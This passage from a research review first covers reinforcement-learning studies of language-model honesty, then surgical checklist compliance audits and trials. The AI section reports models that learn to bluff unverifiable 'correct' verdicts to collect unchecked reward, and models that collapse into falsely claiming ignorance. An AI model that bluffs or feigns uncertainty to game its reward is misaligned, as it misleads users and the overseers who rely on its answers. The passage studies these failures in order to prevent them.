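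Every question ended with an instruction to write "I don't know." in the answer box if the model did not know, and only that exact phrase in the box counted as a refusal. A response that explained why the problem had no solution but left the box empty counted as a failure to refuse. Some of the rise from 1% to 81% may therefore have come from the model learning the phrase and where to put it. The earlier fall is harder to explain that way, since training on correct answers usually makes models use the box more. The SelfAware result is also limited because Song and colleagues did not test factual questions that have answers, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

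### When a bluff pays better than a check

A model can also hide uncertainty by making a claim that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with a model that has to say whether a computer program is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. They call such checkable evidence a certificate. No test can fully confirm the answer "correct", so their reward pays for it without checking. On a buggy program, the choice works out as follows:

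1. Answering "correct" is a bluff, and it earns b every time.
2. Answering "buggy" earns r if the certificate is valid. If that happens with probability p, the answer earns pr on average.
3. GRPO reinforces whichever answer earns more, so honest answers should survive if pr is greater than b, or pr/b is above 1.

One of their models gave a valid certificate in 73.5% of its attempts, and the bluff earned a reward of 0.3, so by this rule a valid certificate has to earn more than about 0.41.

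They tested the rule in seven settings with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honest answers. But for the two code models, they narrowed the threshold only to between 0.95 and 2.

In most of the runs, the model solved logic puzzles by deciding whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A proof establishes a "yes", and a complete list of everything that does follow establishes a "no". The researchers deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 for a "yes" without a valid proof. They measured honesty as the share of puzzles with the correct answer "no" for which the model answered "no".

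Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered, and a control that Bottman and Oblomkov call the lottery shows why. The lottery paid for "no" at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. At the start it paid the same on average as the checker, but it paid nothing extra for better certificates. Final honesty on the easier puzzles was:

| pr/b at the start | With the checker | With the lottery |
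|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% or 1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing earns more reward than honesty at first, and honest attempts become rarer. But the checker also makes the remaining attempts more accurate. Their success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, above the roughly 81% at which honesty starts to earn more. The race in the paper's title is between certificates improving and honest attempts disappearing. Under the lottery, nothing pushed the success rate up, so bluffing always prevailed when it earned more at the start.

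### Too little reward for honesty, and too much

In runs slightly above the threshold, the model often became less honest before it recovered. Half of the programs in training were correct, so training reinforced the answer "correct" on those programs. Because the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, the model also began to call buggy programs correct. This effect weakened as the model settled on the right answer for correct programs.

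The spillover also works the other way. If a valid certificate earns too much, the model starts calling correct programs buggy. The table shows one coding model with 3 billion parameters, with one run of 100 steps at each ratio:

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, after falling to 0% | 97% |
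| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

Bottman and Oblomkov had used measurements made before training to estimate this ceiling at a ratio of about 2.2, which fits the last two rows. They also trained the coding model only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25. The early dip disappeared, but after 30 steps the model labeled every correct program as buggy.

Training a model first with a generous reward can help it stay honest under a less generous one later. On the harder puzzles, the researchers first rewarded only valid certificates, then switched to a reward that put the original model at a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. Without the generous first stage, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and then only partly recovered.

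The researchers tested whether the collapsed models could still tell the puzzles apart by using a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. In ten collapsed models, it still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But its scores had shifted, so the original cutoff put 55% to 98% of the "no" puzzles on the "yes" side. The models therefore still contained information that distinguished the puzzles, though their answers no longer reflected it. That makes "bluff" a fair word for the answers, but it isn't evidence that the models intended to deceive.

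Bottman and Oblomkov compare their unchecked reward with the partial credit for rejected counterexamples in the study of false theorems. An ordinary format reward is different if every response earns it, because it adds the same amount to the bluff and the certificate. But certificates are longer and easier to format incorrectly. Suppose the bluff earns 0.3, an honest attempt at a certificate averages 0.31, and correct formatting adds 0.2. If one attempt in ten is malformed, honest attempts average 0.49 and the bluff earns 0.50, so the format reward makes bluffing score higher. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this case, but FrameThinker's video model faced the same choice between an easy answer and error-prone actions.

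### Paying for "I don't know"

The most direct remedy is to score abstentions separately from errors. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained a version with a two-way reward that gave −1 for anything but a correct answer. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

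| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way, abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, abstention earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-way reward nearly eliminated abstention because it made both abstentions and errors less likely in any group with a correct answer. With the three-way reward, an abstention scores above the group's average whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

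Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But they judge by accuracy minus the error rate, which is also the reward formula in that run. If each abstention counts as half a correct answer, the version that earned 0.5 for abstaining scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best choice depends on how much an error harms the user compared with no answer. With a reward of 0 for abstaining, accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the two-way reward, but there were half as many errors, which is worthwhile for most factual questions.

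Small changes in the reward can have a much larger effect. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If the reward for "I don't know" is *a*, answering has a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Before training, and without the fifth option, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

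| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite: abstained | Granite: correct | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 38% | 7% | 46% | 7% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

Granite's abstentions rise sharply where the threshold passes its average accuracy. A reward of 0, which worked well for Wei and colleagues, made Granite abstain on most questions. The test had only about 100 questions, but a change from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

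Jha and colleagues used a format reward for the medical questions and none for mathematics, where training without worked examples left the abstention rate at zero. The task changed too, so this isn't evidence that format rewards help models abstain. Before training, Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its mathematics responses, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then taught it the phrase through supervised training on the medical questions, with a random 30% of the answers relabeled as "I don't know". After reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a slightly different reward for abstaining, this version abstained 39% of the time. Compared with the version that never abstained, its share of wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points and its share of correct answers by 31.

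### When a model stops answering

Granite's 100% abstention rate is as uninformative as constant guessing. Bottman and Oblomkov produced the same failure on grade-school mathematics, where "I don't know" received a guaranteed score and the model came to claim ignorance falsely. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right about 70% of the time when it answered. By their rule, it should keep answering as long as the penalty for an error is below 2.34 points. With a penalty four times that threshold, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With a penalty 25% above the threshold, it still answered 94% of problems because its accuracy rose fast enough to make answering worthwhile.

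Che and colleagues explain why a model that has stopped answering may not start again. Their analysis treats abstention as a switch that the model sets before each answer. All questions share this switch, so if answering everything loses points on average, training pushes the model to abstain even on questions it could answer. As the model answers less often, training produces fewer samples that could show that some answers earn points. A model with a separate switch for each question would not collapse in this way, much as separate copies of the model kept the shared wrong answer from spreading in the multiplication experiment.

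Developers often rely on a penalty for drifting from the starting model to prevent such changes. Che and colleagues show that this penalty's effect weakens along with the reward signal. The penalty is also small. A model that at first answers 88% of questions drifts by about 2.1 units if it stops answering altogether. At a typical weight of 0.01, it loses 0.02 points per question for that drift. By comparison, if errors lose 4.5 points and 60% of answers are right, each answer loses 1.2 points on average.

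Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size once answers are rare. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only if it is at least 82% sure. But in a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 4.5 or 1. A lone correct answer would get +2.65, so training favors answering whenever the model is more likely right than wrong.

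During such a collapse, the average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress. A developer has to track the share of questions answered to notice the problem. In Che and colleagues' tests, the penalty made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering within ten steps, even on questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model later began to answer again. Their proof does not cover ordinary transformers in general, and collapse is not inevitable. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Qwen model gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG when it had no documents. After training, it abstained on about two thirds of the questions but still answered 25% correctly.

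### Confidence as a required field

Che and colleagues' remedy is to take the choice to abstain out of training. The model always answers and always states its confidence, and a program later withholds answers below some threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models this way. Their format has separate tags for the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is:

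reward = C − (q − C)²

As before, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. Suppose the model answers "1912" with a confidence of 0.8. It earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if the answer is right and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 if it is wrong.

If such answers are right 60% of the time, a stated confidence of 0.8 earns an average reward of 0.32, a confidence of 1 earns 0.20, and an accurate 0.6 earns 0.36. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

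Some ways of grading probabilities lack this property. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.31 points on average even if it reported its confidence accurately, but it could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with some of the supporting paragraphs removed, then tested it on that dataset and six others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

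| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The middle row shows the results for a model that had to fill in a confidence field that was not part of its training. The model was right 63% of the time, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that wrote 100% beside every answer would get the same figures. A format reward for the confidence field could not fix this, because a number that never changes still satisfies the format.

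Prompting the same model to analyze its uncertainty first lowered the error only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But on unfamiliar questions its error was 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions could therefore let through many more wrong answers than expected on new ones.

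Applying a confidence threshold to a model's answers afterwards may still work better than asking the model to apply it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with prompts that stated the kind of scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed. Raising the stated threshold barely changed how often the models abstained. The paper cites another study, RiskEval, in which abstention hardly varied with the stated penalty, but filtering answers by the models' stated confidence gave better results. These experiments changed the instructions, not the training, so they don't show that a penalty in the training reward would have as little effect.

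How a prompt offers the option to abstain can matter more than the stated stakes. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions raised abstention by an average of 34.5 percentage points, but made little difference in multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues offered "I don't know" in every question, so their models may refuse much less often when a user's prompt does not mention it.

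## Hospital audits, recordings and interviews on checklist use

Several groups of researchers have watched or recorded surgical teams at work and compared the teams' actions with the patients' records. Staff had marked far more checks as complete than the researchers could confirm. The size of the gap depends on what the researchers accepted as a completed check, much as a model's measured accuracy depends on the answer extractor.

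### Forty-five operations on video

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, studied 45 gynecological operations at a university hospital in Copenhagen. A system called the OR Black Box recorded video, sound and the patient's vital signs in the operating room. The hospital's version of the WHO checklist has 28 items. Staff can see it only on a computer screen, where a nurse ticks the items in the patient's electronic record.

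The researchers counted an item as completed if someone spoke about it during the right phase. They didn't always require the exact words, so a question about loose teeth counted as a check for airway problems. They also noted how many people in the room had stopped other tasks to pay attention.

| Measure | Video | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Sign In took place | 100% | 100% |
| Time Out took place | 100% | 100% |
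| Sign Out took place | 80% | 93% |
| Items completed | 47% | 89% |
| People present who paused | 76% | Not recorded |

If the hospital asked only whether the team had held a Sign In and a Time Out, both sources would show perfect compliance. But the typical Time Out lasted about 40 seconds, and teams covered fewer than half of its eight items. The gap varied widely from item to item:

| Item | Heard on video | Ticked in the record |
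|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at Sign In | 100% | 87% |
| Patient's identity, at Time Out | 100% | 100% |
| Site of the operation, at Time Out | 76% | 100% |
| Critical events the anaesthesia team expects | 22% | 89% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Patient's position | 0% | 96% |

The first row shows the opposite error. Teams confirmed the patient's identity at every Sign In, but in six operations the nurse didn't tick the box.

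Nurses probably ticked some Sign In items as a block, regardless of what the team had discussed. Five of the items concern the risk of aspiration, expected blood loss, antibiotics, medical images and the check of the anaesthesia machine. In 31 of the 45 records the nurse had ticked all five, and in the other 14 none of them. On video, the aspiration risk came up in 30 operations and the images in only one.

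### Checks that took place but did not count

Part of the gap comes from the strict rule for counting an item. Staff did check the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, the sensor for blood oxygen, but the researchers heard each check mentioned in only one operation. Staff counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but in 30 of the 45 they did so outside the period set for Sign Out. When they discussed the patient's position, they usually did so before anaesthesia instead of at Time Out.

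The item totals give a rough idea of how much this matters. With 28 items and 45 operations, there were 1,260 possible ticks. Nurses made 1,086 of them, and the researchers counted 541 items as completed, a difference of 545. Crediting the machine check, the oximeter check and the sponge count in every operation would add 118 items, about a fifth of the difference. Crediting the patient's position every time as well would raise that share to about 30%. The true share could be higher, because other items may also have been done silently and staff sometimes completed Sign In items before the patient reached the room.

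Whether a silent check is good enough depends on the item. A nurse who tests the oximeter without a word has still protected the patient. But if an anaesthetist expects heavy bleeding and doesn't say so, the surgeon learns nothing. Timing can matter too, since an early sponge count may no longer be correct when the surgeon closes the wound.

### Starting, finishing and taking part

*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest gap between recorded and observed compliance. At the hospital studied, patients' notes showed 100% compliance with the checklist, while observers in the operating room found 3.5%. Such a low figure suggests an all-or-nothing standard, under which one missed step makes the whole operation noncompliant. If the checklist had 19 items, as the WHO list does, a team that completed each item 84% of the time,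 independently of the others, would complete the whole list in only about 3.6% of operations. Teams could therefore have carried out most of the checks and still had a compliance rate of 3.5%.

In *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017), observers at 11 hospitals saw teams complete an average of 27% of the checklist, compared with 86% in the records. Teams almost always completed the two items that most obviously prevent a disaster, confirming the right patient in 99% of operations and the right procedure in 97%, but they did little of the rest.

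Observers in five British hospitals followed 294 operations for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013). Their results show how the rate falls as the standard gets stricter:

| Standard | Share of all 294 operations |
|---|---|
| Team attempted a Time Out | 87% |
| Whole team was present for it | 68% |
| Team took an active part | 64% |
| Team shared all the required information | 48% |
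| Team attempted a Sign Out | 9% |

Hospital audits had reported 95% use of the checklist. The rate of attempted Time Outs ranged from 42% to 100% between hospitals but hardly differed between surgical specialties, which suggests that local management and habits mattered more than the type of surgery.

In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), staff at ten hospitals then discreetly observed 854 operations in which they were not involved. Teams nearly always confirmed the patient and the procedure, and in 77% of operations they stopped other activity for the Time Out. They introduced themselves in 30%, discussed the anaesthetist's concerns in 39% and mentioned expected blood loss in 19%. The observers reported that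 physicians participated actively in 71% of operations, and in 9% they thought that most of the team was not paying attention.

The systematic review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found the same pattern in 13 studies of compliance. In eight of them, teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations. Completion ranged from 28% to 85%, and the study with the highest completion rate found only 54% accuracy. The Sign Out phase usually had the lowest rates, some as low as 2%.

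The studies also disagree about who has to speak. One voice was enough for Møller and colleagues, while *Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks* counted an item only if an anaesthetist, a surgeon and a nurse had all confirmed it. A hospital that scores 47% by the Danish rule is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 27% by another. The comparison between observation and record within each study is more reliable:

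| Study | What observers counted | Observed | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance with the checklist | 3.5% | 100% |
| Giles and colleagues | Share of the checklist completed | 27% | 86% |
| Møller and colleagues | Share of items spoken in the right phase | 47% | 89% |

### Doctors' notes in an emergency department

Similar gaps appear in records outside surgery. In the United States, the government's health insurance programs have tied payment to documentation since 1995, and software can fill in standard text automatically. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed nine trainee emergency physicians through 180 patient visits at two hospitals for *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019). Observers watched the physical examinations, and researchers checked audio recordings for questions about symptoms.

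Such questions can cover up to 14 body systems, such as the heart and lungs. The typical note listed all 14, but the typical recording contained questions or remarks about five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems in the notes. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the systems that doctors said they had examined. That figure excludes entries that no observer could verify, such as "respirations unlabored".

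Much of the gap in the symptom questions came from a sentence saying that all other systems were negative, which doctors wrote in 97 of 177 notes. The researchers counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that sentence, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems. Doctors who used it had covered about as many systems as those who listed each one, so the sentence made the notes look more complete but did not shorten the questioning.

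False entries were rarest for the part of the body the patient complained about, where they could do the most harm. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors evidently did the examinations the complaint called for and recorded many others without doing them. That is reassuring about the care, but another doctor who reads the note later can't tell which examinations were done.

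*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared clinical notes with video recordings of 49 visits to clinics for American veterans. Nearly half of the notes referred to information that reviewers could not verify, and the notes left out most of the issues that patients raised. The notes still scored above 4 out of 5 on the reviewers' measures of quality, except for thoroughness.

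### Why staff tick boxes for checks they have not done

Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 29 nurses, 13 surgeons and 9 anaesthetists across Canada by telephone in 2011 for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014). Most said teams went through the list inconsistently, and several said staff marked it complete when it was not.

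Some of the reasons concerned the record. One surgeon said that nurses were inclined to mark the list complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another said that a partly done checklist counted as complete. An anaesthetist described an electronic record with three boxes for the whole list, so one tick could cover many checks. Some hospitals based their audit reports on the nurses' entries, so the audits could not detect partly done checklists that had been recorded as complete.

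Official measures can encourage this separation of form from substance. *Quality statement 6* from NICE, which sets standards for British health care, measures the share of operations with a completed checklist and suggests electronic patient records as a data source. *Compliance with the Surgical Safety Checklist* found that staff at an Italian teaching hospital had filled in every record correctly, although many surgeons admitted leaving others to answer the questions.

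Staff also described problems with timing and rank. Surgeons were often absent when the team was supposed to go through the list. In Copenhagen, gynecologists joined Sign In for only two of the 45 operations. Nurses usually had to start the checks, but the Canadian interviewees said many nurses lacked the confidence to insist when a surgeon resisted. Some surgeons and anaesthetists doubted that the list helped patients or complained that it repeated other checks and delayed operations. All the interviewees said it had added to the nurses' work, largely because of the documentation.

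These interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. Only 51 of the 913 people the researchers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to talk. Most interviewees also credited the checklist with benefits, such as better teamwork and correctly labeled specimens, so they were not simply hostile to it.

### Two British hospitals and one in Africa

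Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) spent 112 hours in operating rooms and interviewed 39 people for *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, which covered two hospitals in Britain and one in a low-income country in sub-Saharan Africa. They distinguish between using the checklist at all, completing every item, and fidelity, which means ticking an item only after actually checking it, at the right time and with the whole team.

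In the British hospitals, teams used the checklist in every operation the researchers saw and filled in the forms completely, but they were less consistent in carrying out the checks as intended. Staff went on preparing equipment during the Time Out, and in one case the anaesthetist remembered the Sign Out only after the surgeon had left. These hospitals audited use of the checklist and could discipline staff who refused to take part. The audits generally did not capture how teams carried out the checks.

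At Mbile, a nurse often completed the form alone. Nurses always ticked the box for team introductions, though the researchers never saw a team introduce itself. They also always recorded that the surgeon had marked the site, though the hospital had no surgical markers. One nurse recorded a specimen as correctly labeled while it was still inside the patient.

Staff could not carry out some of these items. The hospital had too few pulse oximeters, and an anaesthetist explained that many patients would die if staff refused to operate without one. WHO's manual allows a team to go ahead in an emergency and leave the box unticked, but at Mbile the shortage was routine.

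Aveling and colleagues point to fear as the reason for the false ticks at Mbile. Staff did not trust the hospital or the legal system to treat them fairly, and nurses, who were often young women, found it risky to challenge senior male surgeons. An honest "no" would have put a colleague's lapse in writing, which may explain why nurses who were free to leave the sheet blank still ticked boxes falsely when they filled it in. Rewards for a high tick rate are an unlikely explanation, because nobody monitored the checklist and a nurse said that leaving it blank had no consequences.

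At all three hospitals, staff who knew each other thought introductions were silly, and some believed that the errors on the list could not happen where they worked. Yet staff at Mbile had operated on the wrong patients, and staff at one of the British hospitals had operated on the wrong part of a patient's body. British staff also complained that the list duplicated older routines such as equipment counts, which they already carried out very thoroughly. Such counts were not an established practice at Mbile, so the same item required staff there to work in a new way.

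### Items that someone had already handled

Someone may have already dealt with an item that an observer records as missing. Biffl and colleagues note that anaesthetists in Colorado often saw patients in a waiting area just before the operation, which may explain why teams covered the Sign In items in the operating room less than half the time. They also suggest that surgeons may see little reason to discuss blood loss before a routine hernia repair, but they did not record how complex the operations were, so they could not test this.

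*Factors that drive team participation in surgical safety checks* gives more direct evidence from an Australian hospital, where researchers observed ten surgical teams and interviewed 70 people, most of them nurses. Nurses said they always checked the specimen labels and equipment but did not announce it. They described the anaesthetic and surgical staff as two separate teams. The anaesthetic nurse would complete most of the Sign In alone, leaving the boxes for implants and medical images blank, and a surgical nurse would later check those items and tick the boxes. The team as a whole therefore never heard the results of these checks.

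Repeating a check can catch a mistake even when it feels pointless. One nurse in that study described a late-night emergency operation in which an anaesthetist took the patient in and sedated them without talking to the staff. The nurses then looked at the consent form and saw that it was wrong.

### What changed when hospitals acted on the gap

After finding 3.5% compliance, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper checklist with a reusable laminated one and ran an education campaign for all the professions involved. They also coached staff and adjusted the process in response to their comments. Over five rounds of observation, compliance rose to 63%. If compliance required completing all 19 items, as assumed in the calculation above, 63% corresponds to completing each item about 98% of the time. The old records could not have shown this improvement because recorded compliance was already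 100%.

*Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) reports that after a British hospital group introduced a redesigned checklist, compliance reached 91% for Sign In and 94% for Time Out. In a later audit, the figures were 99% and 100%. In a study cited by Gagliardi and colleagues, completion of all items rose from 54% when surgeons led the checks to 97% when each profession led the part of the list most relevant to its work. The improvement lasted at least 18 months.

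These results show that low completion is not inevitable. It is unclear which change made the difference, because Brown and colleagues made several at once and had no comparison hospital. Staff may also have performed better because they knew the project's observers were watching.

### Behavior under observation

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This was plain at Mbile, where teams used the checklist in only a few operations at first but in all of them by the last two days of observation. The researchers' presence did not make staff fill in the forms more completely.

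Other researchers tried to limit the effect. The observers in Colorado were colleagues who hid their purpose from the team. In Copenhagen, the recording system had been running for nearly a year before the study, though staff and patients had to consent to each recording. Berdahl and colleagues told the doctors that the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and revealed its real purpose only afterwards. Three of the original 12 doctors then withdrew their data.

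If people are more careful when observed, ordinary practice is worse than these studies suggest, and the gap between records and practice is wider. Checks that staff do silently or in another room make the gap look wider than it is, because observers miss them. None of the studies measured both errors, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

### Whether skipped items harmed anyone

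These comparisons also can't show whether the missing checks affected patients' health, which is a question for trials that measure complications and deaths. Biffl and colleagues recorded no surgical outcomes. Møller and colleagues heard teams mention antibiotics in only 11% of operations, but they did not check whether patients had received them or later developed infections.

Eight of the Copenhagen patients returned to the hospital within 30 days. Their teams had completed 43% of the Sign In items (compared with 40% across all the operations), 45% of the Time Out items (compared with 47%) and 49% of the Sign Out items (compared with 57%). With so few patients, those differences could easily be due to chance.

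## Trials and natural experiments on whether checklists work

The best-known evidence for the surgical checklist comes from eight hospitals in eight countries, four of them rich and four poor or middle-income. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced WHO's 19-item list and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Both changes were statistically significant. Complications fell at every hospital, but the change was significant at only three.

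The study had no comparison hospitals, and the checklist came with other changes. Each hospital also had a local project leader, staff training, a visit from the researchers and a report on its own weaknesses.

Haynes and colleagues also counted the patients who received all of six basic safety measures, such as a pulse oximeter, antibiotics in the hour before the first cut and a spoken check of the patient and the site. The share rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, which seems too small to explain the whole fall in complications. If the extra 22.5% of patients had started with the average risk of 11%, and the full set of measures had prevented every complication among them, the overall rate would have fallen by about 2.5 percentage points, but it fell by 4. Patients who still missed at least one measure may have missed fewer than before, and team members may have talked to each other more, which the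 researchers could not measure. Some of the fall may also have been unrelated to the checklist.

### A whole province at once

In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. At each of 101 hospitals, they compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it, excluding the three months on either side of its introduction. The comparison covered 109,341 operations before and 106,370 after.

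After adjustment for differences between the patients, the share who died in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71% to 0.65% (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Because deaths were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks, so the best estimate is 9% fewer deaths, but the data are consistent with anything from 20% fewer to 3% more. Complications hardly changed, going from 3.86% to 3.82% (odds ratio 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.03). Unplanned returns to the operating room became less common and blood clots in deep veins more common, but among so many outcomes a few will change by chance.

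### The dispute over Ontario

The result drew quick objections. Four members of the eight-hospital team were among those who wrote to the journal, in an exchange of letters titled *Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* that opens with Robblee, Weiser and colleagues (2014). In a response published by Longwoods, a Canadian health care publisher, doctors who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada called the methods and conclusions troubling and feared that the paper would do patients a disservice. These critics knew the checklist well but had a stake in its success.

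Critics objected that the study lacked the statistical power to find a benefit. Urbach and colleagues replied that it covered more than 200,000 operations, enough to detect effects as large as those in earlier studies. They are right about large effects. The rates from the eight hospitals correspond to about 56 deaths before and 32 after, or an odds ratio of roughly 0.53 with an interval from 0.34 to 0.82, which barely overlaps with Ontario's. But the critics are right that the study could have missed a small benefit. If the fall in Ontario was real, it amounts to about 6 deaths avoided in every 10,000 operations, which would be worthwhile.

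Ontario's figures also include many low-risk operations, but these don't explain the difference. About 61% of the patients went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery. Patients who stayed in hospital started with about the same risk as those in the eight hospitals, yet their death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative fall of 8%.

Critics also thought the follow-up was too short, since a team may need more than a few months to change how it works. Urbach and colleagues had already repeated the analysis with longer and shorter periods and found similar results. They had also found that hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that adopted it late. Neither analysis addresses changes in habits that take years.

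Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, raised the most serious objection in an accompanying editorial. He argued that the most likely reason for the result was that teams had not actually used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported 92% compliance in the first quarter of public reporting and at least 98% in every quarter after that, but observers have found gaps between records and practice, which makes his doubt reasonable.

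Urbach and colleagues accepted that poor adherence might explain the result. But 97 of the 101 hospitals had used a special program or training to introduce the checklist, and the province had followed WHO's recommendations much as other places had. They thought the study measured what hospitals can expect when a government requires a checklist, which may differ from what the checklist could achieve under ideal use.

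Ontario's mortality figures fit two explanations equally well, and the compliance reports don't show which is right. An earlier analysis of three before-and-after studies estimated that the checklist reduced deaths by 43%. If proper use has that effect and only ticking the boxes has none, then Ontario's 9% reduction means that about a fifth of its teams used the checklist properly. If nearly all of them did, the checklist prevents only about 9% of deaths.

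### Complete and incomplete checklists

An obvious way forward is to compare patients whose teams completed the list with patients whose teams did not. One Dutch hospital did this after making the checklist compulsory. Its teams completed the whole list in only 39% of operations. Urbach and colleagues give the odds of death in each group, compared with patients treated before the list came in:

| Checklist | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
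|---|---|---|
| Fully completed | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Partly completed | 1.16 | 0.95 to 1.41 |
| Not completed | 1.57 | 1.31 to 1.89 |

Patients whose checklists were left blank (bottom row) did worse than patients treated before the hospital had a checklist. A blank sheet is unlikely to have harmed them, so they were probably sicker to begin with. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery has less time for the list, and if a patient dies during surgery, the team may never reach the Sign Out. These figures therefore don't establish that completing the checklist prevents three quarters of deaths.

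This kind of confounding can make a useless checklist appear to have a large benefit. Suppose a hospital does 9,000 routine operations, in which 0.4% of patients die, and 1,000 emergency operations, in which 5% die. Its teams complete the checklist in half of the routine operations and a tenth of the emergencies, and the checklist has no effect.

| | Routine | Emergency | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
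| List completed | 4,500 | 100 | 23 | 0.50% |
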